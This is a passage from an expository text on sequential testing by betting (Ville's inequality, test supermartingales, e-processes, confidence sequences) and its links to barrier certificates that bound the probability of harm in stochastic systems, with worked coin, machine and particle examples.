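Abraham Wald, whose theorem on collectives had provoked Ville's objection, published such a test in 1945. It requires an alternative hypothesis to compare with the claim. Suppose the claim is that a coin is fair and the alternative is that it lands heads 60% of the time. After each toss, the statistician updates the likelihood ratio, the probability of all the tosses so far under the alternative divided by their probability under the claim. A head multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a tail multiplies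 it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

If the coin is fair, the expected multiplier is 1, so the ratio is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. It is also the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets 20% of her money on heads at every toss. By Ville's inequality, the ratio ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so the statistician can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair as soon as it does. She can also stop and accept that hypothesis if the ratio falls to 1/20. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the inverted ratio is a martingale, because 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the chance that the original ratio ever falls to 1/20 is at most 5%.

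Ramdas and Wang used simulations to compare this test with the best test that has a fixed number of tosses. The fixed test needs 280 tosses to hold both kinds of error to 5%, and it rejects if at least 154 are heads. The sequential test takes 138 tosses on average if the coin is fair, 139 if it lands heads 60% of the time, and 76 if it lands heads 65% of the time. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, halfway between the two hypotheses, the sequential test takes 235 tosses on average, and both tests reject about half the time.

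### Splitting the money over many alternatives

Wald's test has trouble with the 55% coin because the gambler bets as if the chance of heads were 60%. After 2,000 tosses with 1,100 heads, her wealth is 1.2^1100 × 0.8^900, about 0.76, so she has made no money even though the coin is plainly unfair.

In work that began in 1967, Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins removed the need for the gambler to pick one alternative. She divides her starting money among many gamblers, each betting on a different alternative, and adds up their money. A sum of martingales is a martingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. Darling and Robbins also dropped Wald's lower line, so if the data do not refute the claim, the statistician need not accept it and can keep collecting data. Robbins gave a broad account of the work in 1970.

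For the coin, suppose she spreads the money evenly over every chance of heads between 0 and 1. If k of the first n tosses are heads, her total wealth is

2^n / ( (n + 1) × C(n, k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tosses are heads. For 1,100 heads in 2,000 tosses this is about 620. Any bias, in either direction, eventually sends it past every level. Over a shorter run she pays for her caution. With 100 tosses she needs 66 heads to reach 20, while the ordinary test rejects at 60. The loss is bounded in a useful sense, though. If she gives a share w of her money to some alternative, she always has at least w times what she would have had by betting everything on it. That is a fixed factor, and her wealth grows exponentially.

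Ville had averaged over strategies in the same way in 1939, but Ramdas and colleagues say these ideas occupied only a small niche of statistics until around 2017.

### A bet on a bounded outcome

Likelihood ratios require a probability for every possible observation, but many claims specify much less. For example, "the average damage per run is at most 10% of the cargo" limits only the average and leaves the rest of the distribution open. When interest in anytime-valid tests revived, much of the new work addressed claims of this kind. Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas, Jon McAuliffe and Jasjeet Sekhon (2020) showed that many separate inequalities in the literature could be derived from supermartingales of one exponential form. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2024), by Ian Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, studied a simpler bet for outcomes with a known range. Harrie Hendriks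 had independently suggested the same bet in 2018.

Let X be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as the share of its cargo that a robot damages, or 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. The claim being tested is that, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of the next X is at most m. A gambler who doubts this can buy tickets for m each, and each ticket pays X. If the claim is true, the expected payout of a ticket is at most its price.

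Before each observation she buys λ tickets for every unit of wealth she has. They cost λm, so she keeps 1 − λm in cash, and λ can be at most 1/m because she cannot spend more than she has. The tickets then pay λX. Her wealth W changes by the factor

W(n) = W(n−1) × [ 1 + λ(X(n) − m) ].

Statisticians call λ the betting fraction. The statistician may change it after each observation, using anything she has seen, but must fix it before the next observation.

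Her wealth never falls below zero, because X is at least 0 and so the factor is at least 1 − λm. Since λ is already fixed when X(n) arrives, the expected factor given the past is 1 + λ × (the expected value of X(n) given the past − m). If the claim is true, that expected value is at most m, so the expected factor is at most 1. Her wealth is then a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A process with these properties under the null hypothesis is called a test supermartingale. The resulting test is anytime-valid, meaning that its error guarantee holds however often she looks and whenever she stops.

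Suppose a manufacturer claims that a machine fails in at most 10% of runs, and the gambler chooses λ = 2. Each unit of wealth buys two tickets at 0.10, which leaves 0.80 in cash. After a success she has 0.8 for every unit she started with. After a failure she has 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. If she sees six failures in 20 runs, her wealth is

2.8^6 × 0.8^14 ≈ 21.2,

which is above 20, and she rejects the claim at the 5% level. If run 21 is a success, her wealth drops to 17, but the rejection stands, because Ville's inequality covers the chance of ever reaching 20.

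An ordinary binomial test on 20 runs would reject at five failures, when the gambler has only 6.1, but the engineer would have to commit to exactly 20 runs. If she applied the test after every run, a machine with a true failure rate of 10% would have about a 9% chance of failing the test within 20 runs, and that chance would keep growing with more runs.

### Choosing the stake

The limit on false rejections holds for any λ, but λ largely determines how soon the gambler rejects a false claim. Suppose the machine fails in 15% of runs, so the claim is false. In 100 typical runs it fails 15 times, and with λ = 2 her wealth shrinks to 2.8^15 × 0.8^85, about 0.03. With λ = 0.55, her wealth grows to 3.4 over the same 100 runs and passes 20 after about 250 runs.

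The average logarithm of the factor matters because it sets the growth rate of wealth that multiplies at every round, as John Kelly argued for gamblers in 1956. For outcomes that are 0 or 1, this average is highest when λ equals (true rate − m) / (m(1 − m)), which is 0.56 for a true rate of 15% and exactly 2 for a true rate of 28%. The gambler with λ = 2 was therefore betting as if the machine failed 28% of the time, and her factors are the likelihood ratios 0.28/0.10 = 2.8 and 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. Glenn Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) calls the 28% her implied alternative. Shafer thinks journals should ask for it before a study begins, because readers can judge whether it is plausible, and an ordinary significance test usually has no unique implied alternative.

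She does not know the true rate, so she can estimate it from earlier runs and set λ accordingly, or split her money over many values of λ, as Darling and Robbins did over alternatives. She has to set λ before seeing each outcome. A gambler who knew the outcomes in advance could set λ = 2 before failures and λ = 0 before successes. She would never lose money and would reach 20 at the third failure, however good the machine was. Trying several values of λ on finished data and reporting the best is a milder form of the same fault. Ramdas and colleagues call this "e-hacking" and concede that betting does not prevent it.

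Betting makes it legitimate to continue someone else's test. Suppose the engineer runs out of funding when her betting wealth is 5. A colleague finds this promising, runs new trials with stakes of his own choosing, and multiplies his money by 4.5. The product, 22.5, is enough to reject the null hypothesis. Starting a second study because the first looked encouraging would undermine an ordinary test, but betting allows it because the decision depends only on past results. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen call this property optional continuation and made it central to *Safe Testing* (2024), which they first circulated in 2019.

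### Confidence sequences

An engineer usually wants to estimate the failure rate as well as test one claim about it. She can get an estimate by testing every possible value at once. For each number m between 0 and 1, a gambler bets against the claim that the failure rate is exactly m, and all the gamblers bet on the same runs. After each run, the engineer keeps the values of m whose gamblers' wealth has never reached 20. The resulting sets, one per sample size, form a 95% confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 95%, all of them contain the true failure rate.

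The infinitely many tests need no correction, because the sequence misses the true mean only if the wealth of the gambler assigned to that mean reaches 20, and she is playing a fair game.

Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, describe each of these games as a race between two horses. A unit bet on the first horse pays X/m, and a unit bet on the second pays (1 − X)/(1 − m). If the true mean is m, both bets return 1 on average. If the true mean is higher than m, a gambler who always puts the same share of her money on the first horse, and more than m, makes a profit on average in every round. The engineer can use the same strategy for dividing the money for every m.

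If she spreads the money evenly over all ways of dividing it, six failures in 20 runs give an interval from 7.5% to 62.7%. The standard fixed-sample interval, Clopper and Pearson's, runs from 11.9% to 54.3%. The sequence still contains 10%, which the gambler with λ = 2 has refuted. The evenly spread gambler has only 5.4 against that value because she also put money on failure rates near 0% and near 100%. The gambler with λ = 2 did better because the engineer who picked that value in advance had a more specific idea of what might be wrong with the machine, which happened to be about right.

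### What the flexibility costs in width

The cost is easiest to see in the sequence that Darling and Robbins built for averages. Suppose that each observation fluctuates around the mean μ no more wildly than a normal variable with standard deviation 1. Then for any λ, the exponential of λ × (sum of the observations − nμ) − λ²n/2 is a test supermartingale. Averaging it over values of λ drawn from a normal distribution with variance ρ² gives a 95% sequence centred on the sample mean, with half-width

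√[ (nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln( (nρ² + 1)/0.05² ) ].

The user sets ρ beforehand, which determines the sample size at which the sequence compares best with other intervals. The table uses ρ² = 0.082, which favours samples of about 100, and compares the sequence with two intervals that are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. The textbook interval has half-width 1.96/√n and treats the average as exactly normal. The other interval uses Hoeffding's inequality and has half-width √(2 ln 40 / n). *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) gives a form of Hoeffding's inequality that needs only the weaker assumption about fluctuations.

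| Observations | Textbook interval | Hoeffding interval | Confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.272 | 0.303 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0272 | 0.0357 |

The confidence sequence is between 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the textbook interval, a range Ramdas and colleagues also report. It needs about 250 observations to be as narrow as the textbook interval is with 100. But much of that gap comes from the sequence's weaker assumption. At 100 observations, the sequence is only 12% wider than the Hoeffding interval, which makes the same assumption but is valid for only one look at the data.

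The gap keeps widening slowly as the sample grows. Averaging over λ in a different way can slow the widening, though with larger constants, but no confidence sequence can avoid it. The average of n observations strays from the mean by about √(2 ln ln n / n) infinitely often, and a sequence that is to contain the mean at every sample size has to allow for this. An interval of 1.96/√n does not, so if one recomputes it after each observation it will eventually miss the true mean, just as an ordinary test repeated after each observation will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

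Whether a betting test needs a larger sample than an ordinary test depends on when the researcher stops. At a fixed sample size, the most powerful ordinary test has more power than any betting test. Ramdas and colleagues report that if she stops as soon as she can reject, the betting test's expected sample size is about the same as, or smaller than, what the ordinary test needs for the same power. They also argue that power is a poor measure of a method meant to accumulate evidence across studies, though a researcher with a budget for exactly 100 subjects may reasonably disagree.

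### When no supermartingale will do

The claim that a mean is at most m allows many distributions, but a single bet is unfavourable under all of them. Other claims are harder to test this way, such as the claim that a coin's tosses are independent and have the same chance of heads, whatever that chance is. Seven tosses that strictly alternate, starting with heads, are some evidence against this claim, but no test supermartingale can reflect that evidence.

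Suppose that M's expected next value is at most its present value for every chance of heads. If the coin lands heads almost every time, the expected next value is almost exactly the value after a head, so M cannot rise after a head. If it lands tails almost every time, the same reasoning shows that M cannot rise after a tail. So M can never rise.

Statisticians get around this with a weaker requirement. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution that the claim allows. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, by Doob's optional stopping theorem, but the converse is false. Ramdas and colleagues picture a separate gambler betting against each distribution, all using the same data. The e-process is the wealth of the poorest gambler at each moment. The poorest gambler never has more than the one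 betting against the true distribution, whose wealth is a supermartingale, so the chance that the e-process ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

In the coin example, every gambler gives the first toss even odds and then predicts that each toss will differ from the last with probability 0.9. The poorest gambler is always the one betting against a chance of heads equal to the share of heads so far, because that chance fits the data best. The lowest wealth is 0.5 after the first toss. After the second, it is 1.8 if the two tosses differ and 0.05 if they match. After seven alternating tosses it is about 32, so the test rejects the claim.

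If the coin is fair, her expected wealth rises from 0.5 after the first toss to 0.925 after the second. This rules out a supermartingale but not an e-process, since 0.925 is still below 1. The guarantee of an e-process holds only from the beginning. With a test supermartingale, someone who starts watching halfway can divide later values by the current one and begin again, because from any point the chance of ever growing 20-fold is at most 5%. The same rule would allow at most a 28% chance of growing from 0.5 to 1.8, but here that chance is 50% with a fair coin.

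The extra generality of e-processes therefore matters when a claim leaves something open that affects the odds of the next observation. Besides the coin, Ramdas and colleagues cite the claim that data come from a density whose logarithm is concave, a large family that includes the normal and exponential distributions. This claim has a useful e-process but no useful test supermartingale. An engineer testing claims about bounded means can ignore the distinction between the two. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen gave a recipe for the best bet at a given stopping time when the claim allows many distributions, but the bets it yields at successive times do not always form an e-process. The terms "e-process" and "e-value", which means a single nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 under the claim, were about five years old when Ramdas and Wang published their textbook in 2025. Ramdas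 and colleagues hold that every anytime-valid test that cannot be improved must rely on nonnegative martingales.

### What the data have to satisfy

The argument for the bet on X requires only that the expected value of the next X, given everything that has happened, is at most m. The runs need not be independent or follow the same distribution. The machine's failure rate can vary between 0% and 10% from run to run, in response to earlier failures or even to the gambler's stakes, and she still has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

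Election audits rely on this freedom. When an auditor draws ballots at random without putting them back, the observations are dependent because each draw changes what is left. Suppose there are 1,000 ballots and the claim is that the reported winner got at most half of them. If 60 of the first 100 ballots are for the winner, then under the claim at most 440 of the remaining 900 are, so the auditor bets on the next draw with m = 440/900, about 0.489. Waudby-Smith, Philip Stark and Ramdas have built audits on such bets.

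The condition has to hold at every step, so a failure rate that is right on average is not enough. Suppose a factory assembles 10% of its machines badly, so that they fail on every run, and the rest never fail. For a machine picked at random, each run considered on its own has a 10% chance of failure, but after one failure the next is certain. With λ = 2, three failures multiply the gambler's wealth by 2.8^3, about 22, so she rejects for every bad machine. That is 10% of cases, twice as often as she intended. Her rejections are correct for the claim she tested, because a bad machine that has failed once has more than a 10% chance of failing next time. She would be wrong, however, to report that the factory's machines fail in more than 10% of runs.

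## Barrier certificates and sequential tests compared, 2023 to 2026

Barrier certificates and test supermartingales rely on the same calculation. Both involve a nonnegative quantity that is not expected to increase, and both use Ville's inequality to bound the probability that it ever reaches a threshold. The two methods differ in their assumptions and in what reaching the threshold means.

| | Barrier certificate | Sequential test |
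| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | B(x(n)), a function of the system's state, frozen at the first escape | M(n), the wealth of a gambler who bets against the claim |
| Start and line | B(x0) and 1 | 1 and 20, for a 5% test |
| Taken as given | The chances of the next state, or a range that contains them | The claim, for the sake of argument |
| Meaning of a crossing | Harm, or a state where the certificate gives no protection | Refutation of the claim |
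| What the probability measures | The chance that a correctly modelled system is unlucky | The chance that the statistician makes an error by rejecting a true claim |
| Role of data | None: the engineer computes the bound before the system runs | Every observation changes the wealth |

An engineer using a barrier certificate and a statistician running a sequential test both start from a statement about the expected next value of a process. The engineer believes the statement and concludes that harm is unlikely, while the statistician tests it against the data. If the process reaches the threshold, the engineer may attribute it to bad luck, but the statistician takes it as evidence that the statement is false.

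### A certificate as a bet

For a system with a barrier certificate B, let M(n) = B(x(n))/B(x0), frozen at the first escape. The claim to test is that the drift condition holds at every safe state the system visits. Under this claim, the expected next value of B is at most its current value, and dividing by the constant B(x0) preserves this inequality. M is also nonnegative and starts at 1, so it is a test supermartingale for the claim.

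*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its monitors on this observation and identifies the bet behind M. Before each step, a gambler can buy tickets for B(x(n)) each, and every ticket pays B(x(n+1)). Under the drift condition, the expected payout is at most the price. If she spends all her wealth on tickets at every step, each step multiplies it by B(x(n+1))/B(x(n)), and the product of these factors simplifies to B(x(n))/B(x0). Her betting fraction, the number of tickets she buys per unit of wealth, is 1/B(x(n)), the largest that carries no risk of debt.

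The test does not use the condition that B is at least 1 at unsafe states. That condition links the gambler's wealth to harm, because an escape brings her wealth to at least 1/B(x0). For the particle that steps up with probability 0.4, the certificate 1.5^(x−10) gives a bound of 1.7%, so an escape leaves her with about 58, which is enough to reject the drift condition at the 5% level. In the four-state example the certified risk is 9.5%, and an escape leaves her with only 10.5. This is not enough to reject at the 5% level, and one escape is consistent with a risk of 9.5%.

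One can also turn a test into a certificate. Let the statistician's wealth W be part of a system's state, and call a state unsafe if W is at least 20. The function W/20 is nonnegative, is at least 1 at unsafe states, and does not rise in expectation if the claim is true, so it is then a barrier certificate. Its starting value is 1/20, which bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at 5%, the test's limit on false rejections.

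### The particle that is going to escape

For the particle that starts at 0, the ratio B(x(n))/B(0) is 1.5^x(n). Wald's likelihood ratio gives the same value when a statistician tests the hypothesis that the particle steps up with probability 0.4 against the alternative that it does so with probability 0.6. Each step up multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each step down multiplies it by 0.4/0.6 = 1/1.5, so after n steps it is also 1.5^x(n). An engineer who chooses 1.5 for the certificate is therefore making the same bet as the statistician, that the particle drifts upwards.

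The likelihood ratio gives a second way to compute the escape probability, because it converts probabilities under one hypothesis into probabilities under the other. The probability that the 0.6 particle ever reaches +10 is the average, over runs of the 0.4 particle, of the ratio on arrival, counting runs that never arrive as zero. The ratio on arrival is always 1.5^10, and the 0.6 particle is certain to arrive, so 1 = 1.5^10 × P(escape). The escape probability is therefore (2/3)^10, the same 1.7%.

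The 0.6 particle is an example of a general construction. For any system, let p(x) be the probability of escape from state x, which is the smallest certificate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first n steps of a run, given that the system eventually escapes, is their unconditional probability multiplied by p(x(n))/p(x0). So if B is the escape probability, B(x(n))/B(x0) is the likelihood ratio of the system conditioned on escape to the original system. Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2022) use the general form of this ratio, the current probability of an event divided by its initial probability, in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*.

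The particle's certificate, 1.5^(x−10), equals its probability of escaping from position x. If a particle that steps up with probability 0.4 is going to escape, it moves until then exactly like one that steps up with probability 0.6, gaining 0.2 per step on average. Escapes are rare, but a particle that does escape takes only 50 steps on average to reach +10 from 0.

The four-state chain works in the same way. The escape probability is 2/21 from state 1 and 1/6 from state 2, which is 1.75 times as high. Among runs that end in escape, the chain therefore moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. From state 2, these runs move to the forbidden state with probability 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary chain. They never move to state 4, because escape from there is impossible.

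If escape is certain, p equals 1 at every state and the ratio stays constant. Conditioning on escape then leaves the law unchanged, so no test can distinguish the two laws.

Other certificates correspond to other alternatives. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is a likelihood ratio against some alternative, which they call the "implied alternative", following Shafer. An engineer whose certificate meets the drift condition with equality has therefore chosen an alternative, knowingly or not. The looser certificate 1.2^(x−10) meets the condition with strict inequality. It corresponds to a particle that steps up with probability 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48, steps down with probability 0.6/1.2 = 0.50, and vanishes with probability 0.02. Because the real particle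 never vanishes, a gambler who bets on this alternative loses 2% of her money per step on average.

### Where the slack goes

The proof of Ville's inequality drops the nonnegative terms. De la Peña and colleagues keep them, which turns the inequality into an equation.

In that proof, the gambler starts with wealth 1 and leaves when her wealth first reaches b or after N tosses, whichever comes first. If D is the total she expects to lose on the tosses she plays because the game is unfavourable, her expected wealth on leaving is 1 − D.

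Now count the same quantity by outcome. If she has crossed the line, she holds b plus some excess. If she has not, she holds whatever is left. Let V be the average excess, counted as zero on paths that do not cross, and let R be the average wealth left on paths that have not crossed, counted as zero on those that have. Her expected wealth on leaving is b × P(cross by N) + V + R. Setting the two counts equal gives

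1 = b × P(cross by N) + V + D + R.

No term on the right is negative, so the chance of crossing is at most 1/b, and it equals 1/b only if V, D and R are all zero.

De la Peña and colleagues illustrate this with a one-round game. The gambler ends with 4 with probability 0.1, with 1 with probability 0.3, and with nothing with probability 0.6. Her expected wealth is 0.7, so D is 0.3. With the line at 3, she crosses with probability 0.1, which contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. She then exceeds the line by 1, so V is 0.1. She ends with 1, below the line, with probability 0.3, so R is 0.3. The four terms sum to 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1. Ville's inequality bounds the crossing probability by 1/3, more than three times the true value of 0.1.

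The equation also holds without a time limit. As N grows, the crossing probability, V and D never decrease and never exceed 1, so they converge. R also converges because the four terms always add up to 1.

To apply the equation to a certificate, set b = 1/B(x0) and multiply through by B(x0):

B(x0) = P(B ever reaches 1) + overshoot + expected decrease + value left over.

All the terms are now in units of probability. There is one more gap, because B must be at least 1 at unsafe states but may also reach 1 at safe ones. The chance that B reaches 1 is therefore the escape probability plus the chance that B reaches 1 but the system never escapes.

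| Source of slack | In a test | In a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overshoot | Wealth lands above 20 | The system jumps to a state where B is above 1 |
| Expected decrease | The claim holds with room to spare | The drift condition holds with room to spare |
| Value left over | Wealth stays above zero on paths that never reach 20 | B stays above zero on paths where it never reaches 1 |
| Safe states where B is 1 or more | No counterpart, since reaching 20 is the rejection | B reaches 1 although the system never escapes |

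Any one source of slack can account for the whole gap between the bound and the true risk. In the next table, the first row shows the exact certificate, and each other row shows a certificate with one kind of slack.

| System and certificate | Bound | Escape probability | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particle, 1.5^(x−10) | 1.73% | 1.73% | None |
| Walk with normal steps, e^(0.4(x−10)) | 1.83% | about 1.45% | 0.38%, overshoot |
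| Particle, 1.2^(x−10) | 16.15% | 1.73% | 14.42%, expected decrease |
| Four-state chain, with B = 0.05 at the safe end state | 14.0% | 9.5% | 4.5%, value left over |
| Particle with its wall moved to +12, 1.5^(x−10) | 1.73% | 0.77% | 0.96%, safe states where B is 1 or more |

The type of slack often shows how to improve the certificate. If the certificate decreases in expectation, the engineer can replace it with a function that meets the drift condition with equality, as 1.5^(x−10) does. If there is value left over, the engineer can subtract a floor. In the four-state example, B never falls below 0.05, so (B − 0.05)/0.95 is also a certificate, and its starting value is exactly 9.5%. When the wall is at +12, the better choice is 1.5^(x−12).

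Overshoot is harder to remove. She could cap the normal walk's certificate at 1, and it would still be a certificate, but its starting value would be the same and so would the slack. The capped function decreases in expectation near the wall, so the 0.38% would come from that decrease instead of from overshoot. To reduce the slack, she would also have to lower B at the starting state.

De la Peña and colleagues give a similar equation for processes that tend to rise, in which the expected total rise is added to the starting value. It shows why bounds of the form B(x0) + cT can be so loose. For the particle that cannot go below 0, the bound of 36% over 100 steps included an expected rise of 0.35% at every step, or 35% in all. But the function 1.5^(x−10) rises on average only when the particle is at 0, which is about a third of the time, so the expected total rise is about 12%. Adding the starting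 value of 1.7% gives about 14%, made up of the 9.7% escape probability and about 4% from paths that have not escaped.

### From a hundred steps to unlimited time

The value left over at step N limits what can still happen after step N. Since a gambler who holds m reaches b with probability at most m/b, averaging over her possible wealth at that point gives

P(cross by N) ≤ P(ever cross) ≤ P(cross by N) + R/b.

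The two outer sides involve only the first N steps. De la Peña and colleagues point out that a finite calculation can therefore answer a question about unlimited time to within R/b.

The engineer can use this to get a tighter bound from a poor certificate. On its own, B(x) = 1.2^(x−10) bounds the particle's escape probability by 16%. With simple arithmetic, she can compute the exact distribution of the particle's position over 100 steps, which gives a 1.6% probability of escape within that time. She then applies the certificate to the particle's position at step 100. The average value of B over the paths that have not escaped is another 1.6%, so the probability that the particle ever escapes is between 1.6% and 3.2%. If she computes 200 steps instead, the range is 1.7% to 1.9%.

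This method is dynamic programming with the certificate B as the terminal value. Starting from zero risk at every safe state gives a lower bound on the unlimited-time risk, and starting from B gives an upper bound. The two bounds meet if B tends to zero on every path that does not escape. In the four-state chain, B has a floor of 0.05, so a gap of 4.5% remains however long the computation runs, unless the floor is subtracted first.

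For a likelihood ratio, R is also the probability that the test has not yet rejected by step N if the alternative is true. De la Peña and colleagues compute it for a test of a fair coin against one that lands heads 60% of the time. With a rejection threshold of 20 and 150 tosses, R is 0.36, so the test misses the biased coin 36% of the time. For the particle's exact certificate, the alternative is a particle that will eventually escape. At 100 steps R is 0.08, so about 8% of escapes take longer than 100 steps.

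Statisticians can lower the threshold when the false positive rate is below the allowed limit. In the same coin test, the test statistic for a fair coin crosses 20 within 150 tosses only 2.95% of the time, although the limit is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 brings this rate to just under 5% and raises the chance of detecting the biased coin from 64% to 71%. The test must then stop at 150 tosses, since a fair coin may cross the lower threshold too often after that.

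A sequential test can sometimes use a lower threshold without a time limit. Suppose the claim is that waiting times are exponential with mean 1, and the alternative is that their mean is 1.25. The average amount by which the likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold when it crosses has a simple formula, and the probability of ever crossing 20 if the claim is true is exactly 4%. Lowering the threshold to 16 raises this probability to exactly 5% and reduces the average number of observations needed if the alternative is true from 121 to 113. An engineer using a barrier certificate cannot choose the boundary of the unsafe region, so she can only report a smaller bound on the same risk.

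When the exact calculation is too large, simulation is an alternative, but the wealth is concentrated on a few paths. De la Peña and colleagues simulated two million runs of a fair coin, testing it against a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. They estimated the lowest threshold that the wealth crosses within 50 tosses at most 5% of the time when the coin is fair. The correct answer is 16.66. Counting the simulated crossings gave 14.29, which is too low to be valid. They then corrected the count using the fact that the average wealth on exit must be 1, and got 16.66. They caution that neither estimate is always on the safe side, and that they do not yet know how often the correction helps.

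### Does every such bound come from a martingale?

A supermartingale is sufficient to show that a system is safe or to test a claim. Three results limit the possibility that some systems are safe, or some claims testable, in ways that no supermartingale can capture.

By Ville's theorem, for every event of probability zero, some betting strategy makes the gambler infinitely rich whenever the event happens. Suppose the event is that a fair coin lands heads forever. The gambler starts with 1 and buys a ticket for 1/2 that pays 1 if the first toss is heads, a ticket for 1/4 that pays 1 if the first two tosses are heads, and so on. The tickets cost 1 in total. If every toss is heads, every ticket pays and her wealth grows without limit. The same method works for any other event of probability zero, with tickets that pay when alarms ring, because there is always a list of alarms such that each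 is sure to ring if the event happens and the nth rings with probability at most 1/2^n.

Ruf and colleagues state a version of Ville's theorem for events of positive probability: an event has probability at most a exactly when some martingale that starts at 1 exceeds every level below 1/a whenever the event happens. For escape, the gambler buys tickets that pay 1 if the system ever escapes. At a price of p(x0) each, her initial capital of 1 buys 1/p(x0) tickets, which are worth p(x(n))/p(x0) in total at step n. The smallest certificate therefore gives the strategy that Ville's theorem guarantees.

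Ruf and colleagues extended the theorem to claims that allow many distributions. They show with an example that an event's probability can't simply be replaced by the largest probability that any of the distributions gives it. In the example, machines are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Machine n has an even chance of never failing, and otherwise it fails exactly once, after n good runs. Every machine therefore gives probability 1/2 to the event "it never fails". An alarm that is sure to ring if the machine never fails must ring after some number m of good runs. The first m runs of any machine numbered m or higher are always good, so the alarm rings with probability 1.

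The right measure therefore considers every alarm that is sure to ring if the event happens, takes each alarm's highest false-alarm probability over the distributions, and picks the smallest. This measure is 1 for "it never fails" and 1/2 for "it fails at some point", since an alarm for the second event can wait for the failure. Ruf and colleagues prove that, with this measure in place of the probability, an event has measure zero exactly when some e-process grows without limit whenever the event happens. For events of positive measure, there are e-processes that get as close as one likes to the corresponding level. An observer can recognise escape when it happens, so its measure is the largest escape probability under any of the distributions.

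The extension needs e-processes for the same reason as the coin of unknown bias did, and the difficulty affects certificates too. Suppose that a robot turns left or right with equal chance. On one model of the building, the left corridor always leads to a fall and the right one never does. On the other model it is the reverse, so the escape probability is 1/2 on both. A single function that meets the drift condition on both models must be at least 1 in each corridor, because each corridor leads to a fall on one of the models. It must therefore be at least 1 at the start, which makes the bound useless. The bound is this loose because it must also hold if the building can switch from one model to the other after the robot turns. The e-process that is 0 until a fall and 2 afterwards gives the right bound of 1/2, because its expected value is never more than 1 on either model. In practice the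 engineer can compute a separate certificate for each model and report the largest bound.

Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen (2020) show that every admissible anytime-valid test, confidence sequence or e-value uses a nonnegative martingale, explicitly or implicitly. A test is inadmissible if another valid test always rejects at least as early and sometimes strictly earlier. If the null hypothesis allows many distributions, there may be a different martingale for each.

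For a claim that specifies a single distribution, a familiar construction produces the martingale from any test that falsely rejects with probability at most 5%. The martingale's value at each moment is the probability, given the data so far and assuming the claim is true, that the test will ever reject, divided by 0.05. This value is never negative, starts at or below 1, and is 20 when the test rejects, so a statistician who rejects as soon as it reaches 20 rejects no later than the original test. If one regards rejection as the unsafe state, the probability before dividing by 0.05 is the smallest barrier certificate.

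Ramdas and colleagues also explain why a test that is valid at every stopping time must limit the probability of ever reaching a wrong conclusion. An adversary who can stop the study at any moment will stop at the first wrong conclusion, so the highest error probability they can achieve is the probability that a wrong conclusion ever appears. Safety over unlimited time has the same structure, because an inspector who watches a robot and chooses when to check it will check when it falls, so the probability of a failed inspection is the probability that the robot ever falls.

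### What the inequality leaves open

The probabilities in a certificate don't include the risk that its assumptions are wrong. If the particle actually steps up with probability 0.45, the bound is still 1.7%, but the true risk is 13%, as before.

A test on the running system can reveal the mistake but may well miss it. With a rejection threshold of 20, the test based on the ratio 1.5^x(n) rejects the drift condition when the particle first reaches +8. The 0.45 particle does this in about 20% of runs. In the other 80% it drifts away from the wall, the gambler loses her money, and the test does not reject the false claim. Other stakes can do better, but failing to reject a claim never proves that it is true.

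The test also does not measure how likely an escape is. Suppose the chance of a step up is 0.4 and the particle has reached +7. The gambler has 17, so the statistician has not rejected, which is correct because the drift condition holds. The particle still has a (2/3)^3, or about 30%, chance of escaping. Cao and colleagues similarly note that an alarm from their monitors is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of escape, and that a system can move towards its unsafe states without triggering an alarm.

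A rejection does not supply a new risk estimate. At +8, the statistician concludes that the particle steps up with probability greater than 0.4. If the true probability is 0.45, the particle escapes from +8 with probability 0.67, and if it is 0.5 or more, the particle escapes with probability 1. To quantify the future risk, the engineer needs an upper limit on the probability of a step up and a certificate that remains valid for every value below that limit.

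## Harm bounds when the dynamics must be learned, 2018 to 2026

The particle is an easy case because one number, the chance of a step up, describes its motion, and its certificate is a short formula. If a neural network steers the machine, finding a certificate by algebra may be hopeless even when the engineer knows the physics exactly, because the network's response to each state is a formula with thousands of coefficients. If she doesn't know the physics, she has to learn it from data, and her bound on the chance of harm then depends on which data she happened to collect.

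### Neural certificates for a known model

Prajna's search needs polynomials, and neural controllers usually aren't polynomials, so engineers can use a second neural network as the certificate, as Zhi and colleagues do. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) used such a certificate to prove that neural controllers stabilise noisy systems. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) then used one to bound the chance of harm.

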